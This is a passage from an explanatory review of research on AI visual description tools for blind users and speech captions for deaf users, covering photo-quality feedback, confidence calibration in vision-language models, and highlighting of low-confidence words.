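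In Garg and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of the people who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description. Most respondents needed two or three photos, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get what they wanted. Respondents also rated how much various problems affected the descriptions and how well the tools helped people judge each problem, both on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a great extent").

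| Problem | Effect on the description | Help from the tool in judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Hand position | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

The gap is widest for distance and hand position. These are users' impressions, and several weren't sure how to answer, especially about rotation and distance. The survey didn't ask about glare separately from lighting, though Garg and colleagues list reflective packaging as hard to photograph.

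Seeing AI guides people while they aim the camera. It beeps as a barcode or product comes into view, and in Document mode it announces which edges of the page it can detect. Of Garg and colleagues' respondents, 14 described the beeps positively and 27 had negative or mixed experiences. One called the search for a barcode "a game of hot and cold". Others found that the app pushed them to fit a whole object into view when they wanted only a small part of it.

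A more basic flaw of the edge announcements is that they describe the picture and leave the user to work out how to move the camera. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees explained that "top left corner" means the camera is leaning too far left, so you move it back to the right. The announcements also don't specify how far to move. Another interviewee would hear that the left edge was visible, move down, hear that it was no longer visible, move again, and lose the right edge.

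Be My AI gives feedback after the user takes a photo. It may suggest taking another or calling a volunteer, and users can ask it whether an object is in focus. Of the 47 people who commented on this in the survey, 26 were positive. The complaints were mostly that the feedback said what was wrong with a photo but not how to fix it. One respondent pointed out that many users have been blind since birth, and "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". Only six of the 86 people asked were "very" or "extremely" confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough, even after the tool had told them it wasn't.

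People want directions they can follow without having to picture the camera frame, much like those a sighted helper gives. One interviewee who needed a password from a computer screen called Aira, and the agent said to go left, go right, or move closer. Another suggested that an app reading a bottle could detect words running off the edge and tell the user to rotate the bottle. A third asked for guidance "focusing on where you want the camera to be".

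### Telling people what is in the photo

A tool can also describe the photo's quality and let the user decide what to do. Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*, built this into MYCam, an app that people train on their own belongings by photographing each one 30 times. After every photo, the app announced any of four faults it had found:

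- The object was cropped, meaning that the box the software drew around it touched the edge of the picture.
- The object was too small, filling less than an eighth of the picture.
- The photo was blurry, which the software judged by looking for sharp edges between light and dark and finding too little variation.
- The user's hand was in the picture.

At the end of each set it also gave percentages for how much the photos varied in background, viewing angle and size.

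Twelve blind people tried MYCam at home, training it to distinguish bags of Fritos, Cheetos and Lay's. Their number, ages and levels of sight match those in Hong and Kacorri's grocery study, so this may be the same group. At the start, about 56% of photos cut off part of the bag, but this fell to about 37% by the ninetieth and last photo. Ten of the 12 found the descriptions useful.

The fall in cropping is encouraging but weak evidence that the descriptions helped. Everyone heard them, so there was no comparison group, and people may have improved with practice. The difference in cropping between the three sets of photos wasn't statistically significant. The trained models also remained poor: they were right on 65% of participants' own test photos, where guessing among three snacks would give 33%.

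The descriptions were also often wrong. Their correlation with a researcher's inspection of the photos ranged from 0.23 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. One participant heard that a hand was in the photo, knew that it wasn't, and lost confidence in the whole app, although separate software did the recognition. Another blamed the recognition errors on the same doubtful messages about hands. Wrong feedback about a photo can therefore mislead people about why the model failed.

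Photos took 4.8 seconds each, compared with 2.2 seconds in an earlier study without descriptions, and seven participants found taking 30 photos tedious. One said that hearing "cropped" didn't help without also hearing which way to move. In another earlier study, which guided the camera with sound and vibration, each photo took 10.3 seconds, yet participants said little about the time. Hong and colleagues suspect that following one cue until the object is in the frame is less tiring than hearing a list of faults and trying to fix them all.

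They suggest a similar feature for deaf and hard-of-hearing people who train sound recognisers. Someone who records a doorbell can't hear whether a television was on in the background, but a picture of the recording could show the noise. They cite a study by Goodman and others in which deaf users tended to record examples that sounded much the same. A display comparing the recordings might have revealed this.

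Besides reporting blur and cropping, a system can describe the things in a photo, but designers easily fall back on what a sighted person would notice. *Trying to Piece It Together* (Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) examines privacy tools that blur or mask private items before a photo leaves the phone. Such a tool might hide the wrong object and leave a bank card in plain view. The study explored whether brief descriptions of an object's colour, dimensions and distance could help blind people notice such mistakes. The researchers interviewed 26 people and then ran seven focus groups with 16, using fictional audio examples.

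Most participants didn't find descriptions of colour, size and distance useful. Colour was the least popular, particularly among people born blind. Size doesn't identify an object, since a wallet and a phone can be the same size, and distance depends on where the camera is. Participants preferred the tool to name the object, mention any text or logo on it, and list several things around it, which they could compare with what they knew of the room. Someone sitting at their own desk can judge whether the camera is pointing the right way from "a mug, a keyboard and an envelope", but not from "brown, 20 centimetres wide". Because the examples were fictional, the study shows what people would like to hear but not how many errors it would help them catch.

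### How far a photo warning can go

Even perfect feedback about the photo would miss some errors, because models also misread good photos. To estimate how often this happens, Garg and colleagues collected 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. Of these, 729 had no noticeable flaws and 1,130 were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. They asked four models, all from 2025 or earlier, to identify each product, and counted an answer as correct only if it also got the brand and variety right.

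| Model | Wrong on clean photos | Wrong on flawed photos | Share of all errors that fell on clean photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11 of 729 | 284 of 1,130 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 of 729 | 320 of 1,130 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 101 of 729 | 632 of 1,130 | 14% |
| Molmo 72B | 96 of 729 | 722 of 1,130 | 12% |

If an app used GPT-4.1 and warned its user about every flawed photo, the warnings would cover 284 of the 295 errors, but also 846 correct answers. A user who rejected every answer that came with a warning would throw away about three correct answers for each wrong one. That user would do better than Ben, who doubted his 100 labels at random, but much worse than Carla. The warning works better as a reason to take another photo, although Hong and Kacorri's participants varied their angles and backgrounds and still found only half of the errors.

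The exact proportions depend on how Garg and colleagues chose the photos. They left out borderline cases and pictures that most people couldn't describe, and they used human judgments of quality, which are more reliable than MYCam's. With more ordinary photos and an automatic detector, the warnings would probably separate right answers from wrong ones less reliably.

Software could also correct some flaws without bothering the user. GPT-4.1 identified 78% of products when the photo was only blurred, but 57% when it was also rotated, so the app should turn pictures the right way up itself.

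Garg and colleagues selected flawed photos that at least three out of five people had been able to describe, and the researchers had identified the product in every one. So the 284 photos that GPT-4.1 got wrong were good enough for a person. A message that "the photo isn't good enough" blames the photographer for the model's failure, and blind users are already inclined to blame themselves. One of Hong and colleagues' participants, a woman of 66, retook the full set of 30 photos for two of her three snacks after hearing the app's feedback. Her model was then right 40% of the time. When it failed on the Fritos, she said "that was probably my fault".

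## Confidence signals for images and documents

A warning about photo quality can't help when a model misreads a clear picture. A confidence score rates the answer itself, so a reliable one could show users which readings are worth checking.

Blind users have had little chance to try confidence ratings. In 2024 Alharbi and colleagues wrote that no commercial visual assistance app offered them. That may have changed since, and some apps already expressed uncertainty in words. One called corn on the cob "possibly ice pop". An app can also use a confidence score without showing it. The app in Hong and Kacorri's grocery study said "Don't know" when its confidence was too low, but 24% of the labels it did give were wrong.

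### Where a score comes from

A conventional recogniser chooses from a fixed list, such as the letters of an alphabet or the products in a shop. It gives every item on the list a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

$s_i$ is the raw score of item $i$, and $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. If a recogniser has two candidates, "com" with a raw score of 4 and "corn" with a raw score of 2, the formula gives "com" a probability of 88%, which the app can use as its confidence score.

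These probabilities are often too high. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) explains that neural networks can be very confident in wrong answers. One fix is to raise the temperature. At a temperature of 2, "com" still has the highest probability, but it is 73%. Developers choose the temperature by running the recogniser on examples with known answers and picking the value that brings the scores closest to the results. Cao and colleagues used a related method on a program that classifies photos of moles, and in one case it lowered the score from 82% to 72%.

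A vision-language model generates its answer in small pieces of text, each with a probability. Some companies don't give app developers these probabilities, so an app may have to prompt the model for a confidence score. The model generates that score the same way it generates the rest of its answer.

The two kinds of score can differ widely. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared them on a puzzle in which GPT-4.1 had to pick the piece that a person described. It picked the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities behind its choices averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it to distribute probability across all the available pieces, it gave its chosen piece an average of 55%, much closer to its actual accuracy.

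One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees doubted that confidence scores were meaningful, because the AI "is relying on its own measurements" and can't compare its reading with the original document. The AI can't check its reading of a user's particular page this way, but its scores can still be accurate on average if developers have tested them on enough pages of the same kind.

Developers need to adjust confidence scores using images like the ones users take, and these are hard to find. In Garg and colleagues' collection of product photos, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 1.5% of the clean photos and 25% of the flawed ones. If developers adjusted its scores using only clean photos, the average confidence score could be 98%, which would be far too high for the blurred and badly framed photos that blind people often take.

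Alharbi and colleagues propose that designers explain how a confidence score is produced, and that researchers study whether these explanations help people decide what to trust. A useful explanation would probably have to include who took the test photos, because a statement like "Of the labels we tested with this score, 80% were right" is of little use to a blind user if sighted people took them all.

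### Why calibration isn't enough

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

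$B_m$ is one of $M$ groups, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a system marks 50 answers 90%, of which 40 are right, and another 50 answers 60%, of which 30 are right. The first group is 10 points too confident and the second is exactly right:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{50}{100}\,|0.80 - 0.90| + \frac{50}{100}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.05$$

A second system marks all 100 of its answers 80%, and 80 of them are right. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but like those of the app that marked every label 90%, its scores don't distinguish errors from correct answers. Someone with time to recheck 50 answers would have to choose them at random and would find about 10 of the 20 errors. The first system's scores are less well calibrated but a better guide to what needs checking, because the same person could recheck the 50 answers marked 60% and find 20 of the 30 errors.

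A different measure, AUROC, captures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The system that always gives 80% gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The first system gets 0.62, and a score that always put right answers above wrong ones would get 1.

### How well vision-language models score themselves

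In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer questions about images and state their confidence. The table gives the ECE for six of them. The last two columns cover problems that present the same content, such as a mathematical function, either as a picture or as text.

| Model | Factual questions about images | Problems shown as images | The same problems as text |
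|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.085 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 0.145 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.275 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.198 |

Most of the models were overconfident, some severely. On one set of visual maths problems, GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.535. If its confidence was consistently too high, as the researchers' graphs suggest, its average confidence must have been about 96%. The two models that work with the image as part of their reasoning, o3 and o4-mini, did better than the rest on most tests.

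All the models in the table except o3 had worse calibration with pictures than with text. Xuan and colleagues also tried putting the whole question inside the image, which was their closest test to a photographed page. The models without special training in reasoning then had an ECE above 0.4, and calibration got worse even for o3 and o4-mini.

Training can lower these figures. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that cut the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 in tests on thirteen benchmarks and also made the models slightly more accurate.

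Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, give a good reason to doubt it. They examined whether the confidence of a small model trained this way depended on what it had written about the picture. In one test, they replaced the model's description of the picture with a very different one and left the rest of its reasoning and its answer alone. Its confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% before the training.

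In another test, the researchers hid more and more of the model's reasoning from it before asking for a confidence score. Confidence fell a little at first but rose again when all of the reasoning was hidden. More than half of the trained model's answers contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and these didn't consistently lower its confidence either.

Yang and colleagues note that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it tends to be right on easy and hard questions, without considering how well it read the current picture. This is a subtler version of the system that marks everything 80%. From its confidence scores, a blind user would learn that medicine labels are usually harder than cereal boxes, but not that the model had misread this label. The tests used mainly maths and science problems, so the exact figures may not apply to labels.

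Yang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Du and others, in which the confidence of vision-language models didn't change when image quality was degraded. That would be a serious flaw in an app for blind people, because blurred photos are one of the most common reasons for wrong answers.

Confidence signals can also miss errors caused by similar-looking objects. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, the uncertainty of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rose when the person's instructions were vague. But when similar pieces surrounded the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty hardly changed. The models often placed most of their confidence in a wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones.

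The products that misled Hong and Kacorri's participants felt alike to the touch. Two flavours from the same brand often look alike too, so a confidence score may stay high even when the system identifies the wrong one.

Overall, these models' uncertainty was only a weak guide to their mistakes. A rule that flagged the more uncertain half of their choices would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also flagged 41% to 48% of the right ones. Flagging half at random would flag 50% of each. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these studies, so current models may do better. None of the studies used photos taken by blind people.

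### The skateboarder in Hillary Clinton's photo

Even a good confidence score helps only if it changes what people do. The main experiment on this with blind people is now old. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures that software had captioned. Four captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong and explained that phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed how confident the software was.

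In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us". The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began "I am not really confident", described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant decided that the man must be older, which would explain the tweet's text. She would probably have retweeted it as a photo of a skateboarder, even though she had said that she trusted the captions only 50% and normally checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it.

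Another tweet, about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people, had a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet. One participant supposed that the tennis player might be gay. Another wondered what a racquet had to do with the story. Both noticed that the caption didn't fit the tweet, but assumed they were missing a detail. The second participant said the confidence phrases were the least useful information in the captions, since most people would know that a computer had written the captions.

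MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each judged ten tweets. Everyone heard the same captions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of expressing confidence. The key phrases for a picture of a cat were as follows.

| | Chance of being right | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "an 80% chance" | "a 20% chance I'm wrong" |
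| Words | "really confident" | "a small chance I could be wrong" |

Four of the captions fitted their tweets well, four fitted badly, and two were in between. All four that fitted badly were at least partly wrong.

Neither the wording nor the choice between numbers and words affected people's trust in the captions as a whole, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. Differences between the wordings appeared when the researchers separated the captions by how well they fitted the picture. People who heard about the chance of a caption being wrong trusted the badly fitting captions less than other participants did (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). They found the well-fitting captions more helpful (4.0 against 3.8).

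MacLeod and colleagues conclude that captions should emphasise the chance of error, but the evidence for this is thin. The differences are small, and the analysis seems to have treated each person's four ratings as coming from four people, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. The wording also had problems. One caption was given a 23% chance of being right in one version and a 67% chance of being wrong in another, which is inconsistent. At the highest level of confidence, the phrase meant to emphasise error, "There's no way I'm wrong about this", emphasised certainty instead.

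A bigger problem is that a caption can fit the tweet and still be wrong. On a tweet asking for wildlife photos, one caption described a bear swimming, but the picture showed two otters. Another gave a 94% chance of broccoli on a plate of pasta with pesto. If mentioning possible errors makes people rely more on their own sense of what's plausible, it will help them with the skateboarder but not with the otters. The confidence level might have helped with both, but it had almost no effect on trust, which averaged 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones. That may have been for the best, since the software gave a 98% chance that an alligator on a golf course was a horse.

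### A number, a word, or nothing

Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether a confidence score would be worth hearing. One person, whose cat an app had described as a rattlesnake, would have preferred "10% rattlesnake", which would at least have hinted that something about the colour of the fur had caused the error. The mistake was funny because the owner knew there was no snake. A 10% score would be more useful to someone who didn't know what was in front of them, although at such low confidence it might be better for the app to report that it can't identify the object.

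Another interviewee wanted an accuracy score for documents, so that they could save time by going straight to a human reader when a scan was only 80% or 90% accurate. But a score for a whole page needs careful wording. Lee and colleagues' English pages averaged 599 words, so 90% accuracy would mean about 60 wrong words. Even 99% accuracy would mean about six, and the listener wouldn't know whether they included a date or a dose.

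"90%" could also mean a 90% chance that the entire page is right, which is a much stronger claim. If each of the 599 words independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be $0.99^{599}$, or about 0.2%.

A third person preferred words such as "uncertain" or "possible", and especially wanted a marker at the doubtful place in the document. Such a marker would avoid most of these problems, because the listener could go back to the marked word and have it spelled out.

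Others saw no use for a confidence score. "Either it's working or it's not working," said one, who had too much going on to listen to more information. A sighted person can ignore a number in the corner of a screen, but a spoken one takes up time whether or not the listener wants it. If an app adds two seconds to every answer and nine answers in ten are right, most of the added time is spent on answers that needed no warning. Speaking only when confidence is low would be quicker, but users might then take silence to mean the answer was safe to trust.

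Blind people also want chatbots to signal uncertainty when giving technical help. For *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who used AI to solve computer problems, and nine wanted it to be open about its limits. One would "rather it say 'I don't know'" than give a wrong answer that sounded right.

Another suggested that an answer should specify which screen reader version it was for. This is more useful than a percentage because users know which version they have and can tell at once whether the answer applies. A document reader might similarly report that "the last line runs off the edge of the photo", which the user can act on.

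### What scores do to people's decisions

Most experiments on displayed confidence have used people who could see the material and judge it for themselves. Cao and colleagues showed 50 people 15 photos of moles and asked whether each mole was harmless or cancerous. They then showed them a program's answers, which were right for 12 of the 15, and let them change their own. One group saw no score, a second saw the raw percentage, and a third saw the corrected percentage. The fourth saw the corrected score as a frequency: of 100 similar photos, the program would call 72 harmless, and 51 of those 72 would really be harmless.

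Only people given frequencies became more likely to switch to the program's answer as its confidence rose. Plain percentages had no detectable effect. But frequencies didn't detectably reduce overreliance. When the program was wrong and people had initially disagreed with it, they switched to its wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and 8 of 18 with no score. These numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction.

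The confidence score was part of the problem. The program classified one cancer as harmless with a raw confidence of 94%, but 86% of participants had judged it correctly before they saw the program's answer. If they had followed the score, they would have abandoned a correct judgment.

Frequencies would also be slow to hear. At 200 words a minute, the 22-word sentence the participants read would take nearly seven seconds, about as long as Hong and Kacorri's participants initially took to judge a whole label.

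People seldom notice when confidence scores are miscalibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Groups shown confidence scores averaging 60%, 70% and 80% adopted the AI's suggestions 40%, 57% and 70% of the time, respectively. The AI's help raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the scores were calibrated, but by only about 7 when they were too low or too high. Just 26% of those with the overconfident AI realised it was overconfident.

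In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But people with the overconfident AI adopted fewer of its suggestions overall, 46% instead of 70%, and rejected good advice along with the bad. Their accuracy improved no more than it had without the warning.

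Blind users at home are mostly in the same position as the first group. They rarely find out which answers were wrong, so they have little chance of noticing that answers an app marks "90%" are right only 70% of the time. They may also have fewer alternatives when they doubt an answer. Li and colleagues' participants could identify 65% of the photos unaided, so they still had a reasonable answer of their own when they doubted the AI. A blind person who doubts a reading of a letter usually has to take another photo or find someone to look at it.

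In some ways, though, blind users may benefit more from a score than sighted people. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which people followed high-confidence advice more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A blind person checks things differently from a camera, so if a score is low because the camera got a poor view of a label, shaking the can may still reveal what is in it.

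The part of Poelitz and colleagues' study with human participants comes closest to the situation of someone who can't see the input. In it, 210 people without visual impairments read recorded conversations in which a person told the AI which puzzle piece to place. Most couldn't see the AI's board and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the move. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and the AI's 36% accuracy on these puzzles.

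| What participants had to go on | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Wrong share of accepted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | about 63% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | about 56% |
| The same, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | about 46% |
| The same, with a hedge wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | about 59% |
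| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | about 45% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones at all. With hedges in the right places, they did about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers placed those hedges using the correct answers, which no real app has. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct moves, and people's acceptance of those moves dropped from 87% to 49%.

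Compared with the description alone, the AI's own hedges made people less likely to accept both right and wrong moves, and no better at telling them apart. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that carried no hedge, 62% instead of 56%. That difference could easily be chance, but it's what one would expect if people found the lack of a hedge reassuring.

The precise description helped without a confidence estimate because the participants knew which piece the person in the conversation had asked for. Similarly, a blind shopper looking for chicken broth can reject "a can of diced tomatoes." Someone opening a letter from a stranger doesn't know what it should say, so they have less to check a fuller description against and depend more on an accurate confidence score.

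## Marking doubtful words in captions and transcripts

Many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score, so a caption display could underline the words most likely to be wrong. Unlike a spoken percentage, an underline takes up no listening time, and it marks a particular word instead of rating a whole page. Whether it helps depends on how many of the underlined words are wrong, and on what a reader who can't hear the speaker can do about them.

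### From a score to a highlight

Like a vision-language model, a speech recogniser writes text in small pieces and gives each one a probability. Because these probabilities are often too high, some developers train a second network to estimate confidence from the recogniser's internal calculations, as Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) explain in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Software then combines the scores of the pieces into one score per word, from 0 to 1.

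A developer turns scores into highlights by choosing a threshold, and the display marks every word that scores below it. Suppose a doctor says "You should not take more than fifteen milligrams", and the caption reads "You should take more than fifty milligrams". The number is wrong and "not" is missing. Suppose also that "fifty" scores 0.81, "milligrams" 0.90, "more" 0.93, and the other words at least 0.96.

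Two measures describe how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of highlighted words that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors that are highlighted.

| Threshold | Highlighted words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | none | no highlights to judge | 0 of 2 |
| 0.85 | fifty | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.95 | fifty, milligrams, more | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

Raising the threshold usually marks more errors but also more correct words. No threshold can catch both errors in this caption, because the word "not" is missing and so can't be marked.

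### Omitted words

A recogniser scores only the words it writes, so a word it leaves out can't be highlighted. The words on either side may not score low either. If "should not take" loses its "not", the remaining "should take" is still ordinary English. Omissions are especially dangerous for someone who can't hear the speech, because the remaining sentence can be fluent, have no highlights and mean the opposite of what the speaker said.

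Omitted words are also common. Kuhn and colleagues counted 7,489 of them in 810 transcripts of three-minute recordings, or about nine per transcript, and had to leave them all out of their analysis of the scores.

Newer systems still drop words when people speak quietly. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that four current dictation systems had error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech but lost between 7% and 31% of the words in whispered speech. In one system, the main cause was separate software that detects speech, which discarded quiet audio before it reached the recogniser. Making this software less strict cut the missing words from 32% to 6%. Confidence scores for individual words could not have revealed the loss, because the recogniser never processed the discarded audio.

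A display could still mark the gap. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a detector that estimates how likely it is that words are missing between each pair of transcribed words, and how many. It uses the audio that the recogniser passed over before writing its next word. A caption could then read "You should [?] take more than fifty milligrams", which would at least give the patient a reason to ask.

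### How well the scores find errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings, which averaged 466 words each. The word error rate in the table is the number of wrong, extra and omitted words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Average score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
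| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

About half of the highlighted words were wrong, and about half of the wrong words had no highlight.

By the Whisper figures, a 466-word transcript with an 8% error rate would have about 37 errors. With a recall of 0.54, the highlights would catch about 20 of them. With a precision of 0.48, they would also mark about 22 correct words.

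| | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 20 | 17 |
| Correct words | 22 | 407 |

Highlighted words are wrong 48% of the time, compared with 4% for words without a highlight. But the reader sees 42 highlights in three minutes, about one every four seconds, and more than half of them mark correct words.

This calculation treats all 37 errors as words on the screen, although some are omissions. Omissions made up a little under a fifth of the nine recognisers' errors. If that share also held for Whisper, about seven of the 37 errors would be omissions. The highlights would then mark about 16 of the other 30 errors and about 18 correct words, leaving 21 errors unmarked.

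The scores perform this poorly partly because errors are rare. There are more than eleven correct words for every wrong one, so even if only a small share of correct words score low, they can outnumber the low-scoring errors. This can happen even with Whisper's respectable AUROC of 0.83, which is the chance that a correct word scores higher than a wrong one.

A real app would probably do worse than the table suggests. Kuhn and colleagues compared each transcript with the correct text, then chose the threshold that gave that transcript the best balance of precision and recall. A live captioning app has to set its threshold in advance. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, and it varied widely from one Whisper transcript to the next.

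### Newer error detectors

Detectors trained to find errors do better than a recogniser's own probabilities. Parashar and colleagues tested theirs on recordings from microphones across the room, which is roughly what a phone on a meeting table picks up. They counted errors in word pieces, and only those that a microphone close to the speaker would have avoided.

| Recordings | Share of pieces wrong | Errors found at 50% precision | Errors found at 70% precision |
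|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 22% | 62% | 33% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 (meetings) | 16% | 69% | 39% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 25% | 80% | 49% |
| DiPCo (dinner parties) | 19% | 37% | 10% |

For comparison, a standard measure of how uncertain the recogniser was about each piece found 24% to 50% of the errors at 50% precision. The new detector's results can't be fairly compared with those of Kuhn and colleagues, though they look better, because high precision is easier to reach when a fifth of the text is wrong than in a transcript with an 8% error rate. With a fifth of the text wrong, even randomly placed highlights are right a fifth of the time.

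The same problem affects results that report a false positive rate, the share of correct words that a detector flags. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a trained detector found 52% of the errors in one test, compared with 42% for a measure based on the recogniser's own uncertainty. The trained detector also flagged just under 10% of the correct words. At those rates, it would highlight about 19 errors and 41 correct words in the 466-word transcript.

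Parashar and colleagues use their detector to ask the speaker to repeat a few words rather than to mark those words for a reader. The speaker knows what they said and can resolve the doubt in seconds, whereas a deaf reader who sees an underlined word knows only that it may be wrong.

### Correcting a live transcript

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether highlights help people fix errors. Thirty-six native German speakers without hearing impairments corrected three German Whisper transcripts with error rates of about 6%. They edited while the recording played and couldn't replay it.

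Each participant worked once without highlights, once with a balanced threshold and once with a high one. The balanced threshold put a wavy red underline, like a spellchecker's, under about 4% of the words. The high threshold underlined 13% to 21%. The researchers told participants that the underlines could mark correct words and miss errors.

| | No highlights | Balanced threshold | High threshold |
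|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors removed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Rating of the transcript's quality (out of 7) | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (out of 7) | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Neither the share of errors removed nor the quality ratings differed significantly between conditions. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlights, ten found them irritating and seven said they had begun to ignore them. The balanced version got 18 votes, no highlights got 16, and the high threshold got four, while two people had no preference. These counts add up to 40, so there is a mistake somewhere in the published figures.

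With the balanced threshold, participants were more likely to change underlined errors than other errors, but they removed no more errors overall. The underlines may have drawn attention away from the other errors. It's also possible that low-scoring errors are easier to notice, and that participants would have corrected the same ones without the underlines.

An older dictation experiment suggests that marking doubtful words does shift attention toward them. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) underlined low-confidence words in red for hearing users, with darker lines for lower confidence. According to a later account by the deaf researcher Brent Shiver, people caught more errors when the underlines were correctly placed, but were more likely to miss errors that weren't underlined.

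Kuhn and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to deaf readers. Participants in the study could compare each word with the speech, which was a better way to find errors than the underlines. A deaf reader can't do this, so they might gain more from the underlines, but they would also find it harder to work out the right word.

Live editing is also a demanding test, whereas someone reviewing a transcript after a meeting has time to consider each highlight. Kuhn and colleagues doubt that the scores would help much there either, though they didn't test this. They cite a 2006 study by Burke and others on voicemail transcripts, in which highlighting low-confidence words slightly improved accuracy but didn't make people faster.

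### What deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers thought

The main experiments with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers are old, and the speech recognisers they used made far more mistakes than the best current ones. Shiver (2013), in *Improving Deaf Accessibility to Web-based Multimedia*, argued for showing confidence scores. Deaf people who lip-read already use context to fill in gaps, because many words look alike on the lips, so they might do the same with captions if they knew which words were doubtful.

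Shiver tested this online with 78 Deaf and 17 hard-of-hearing people and later published the results in *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia* (Shiver and Wolfe, 2015). Participants watched four silent videos of a newsreader and answered questions about each story. In one video, high-confidence words were white and the rest were darker.

| Captions | Word error rate | Questions answered correctly |
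|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with colour-coding | 20% | 71% |
| Automatic, without colour-coding | 12% | 69% |
| None | – | 56% |
| Correct, made by hand | 0% | 62% |

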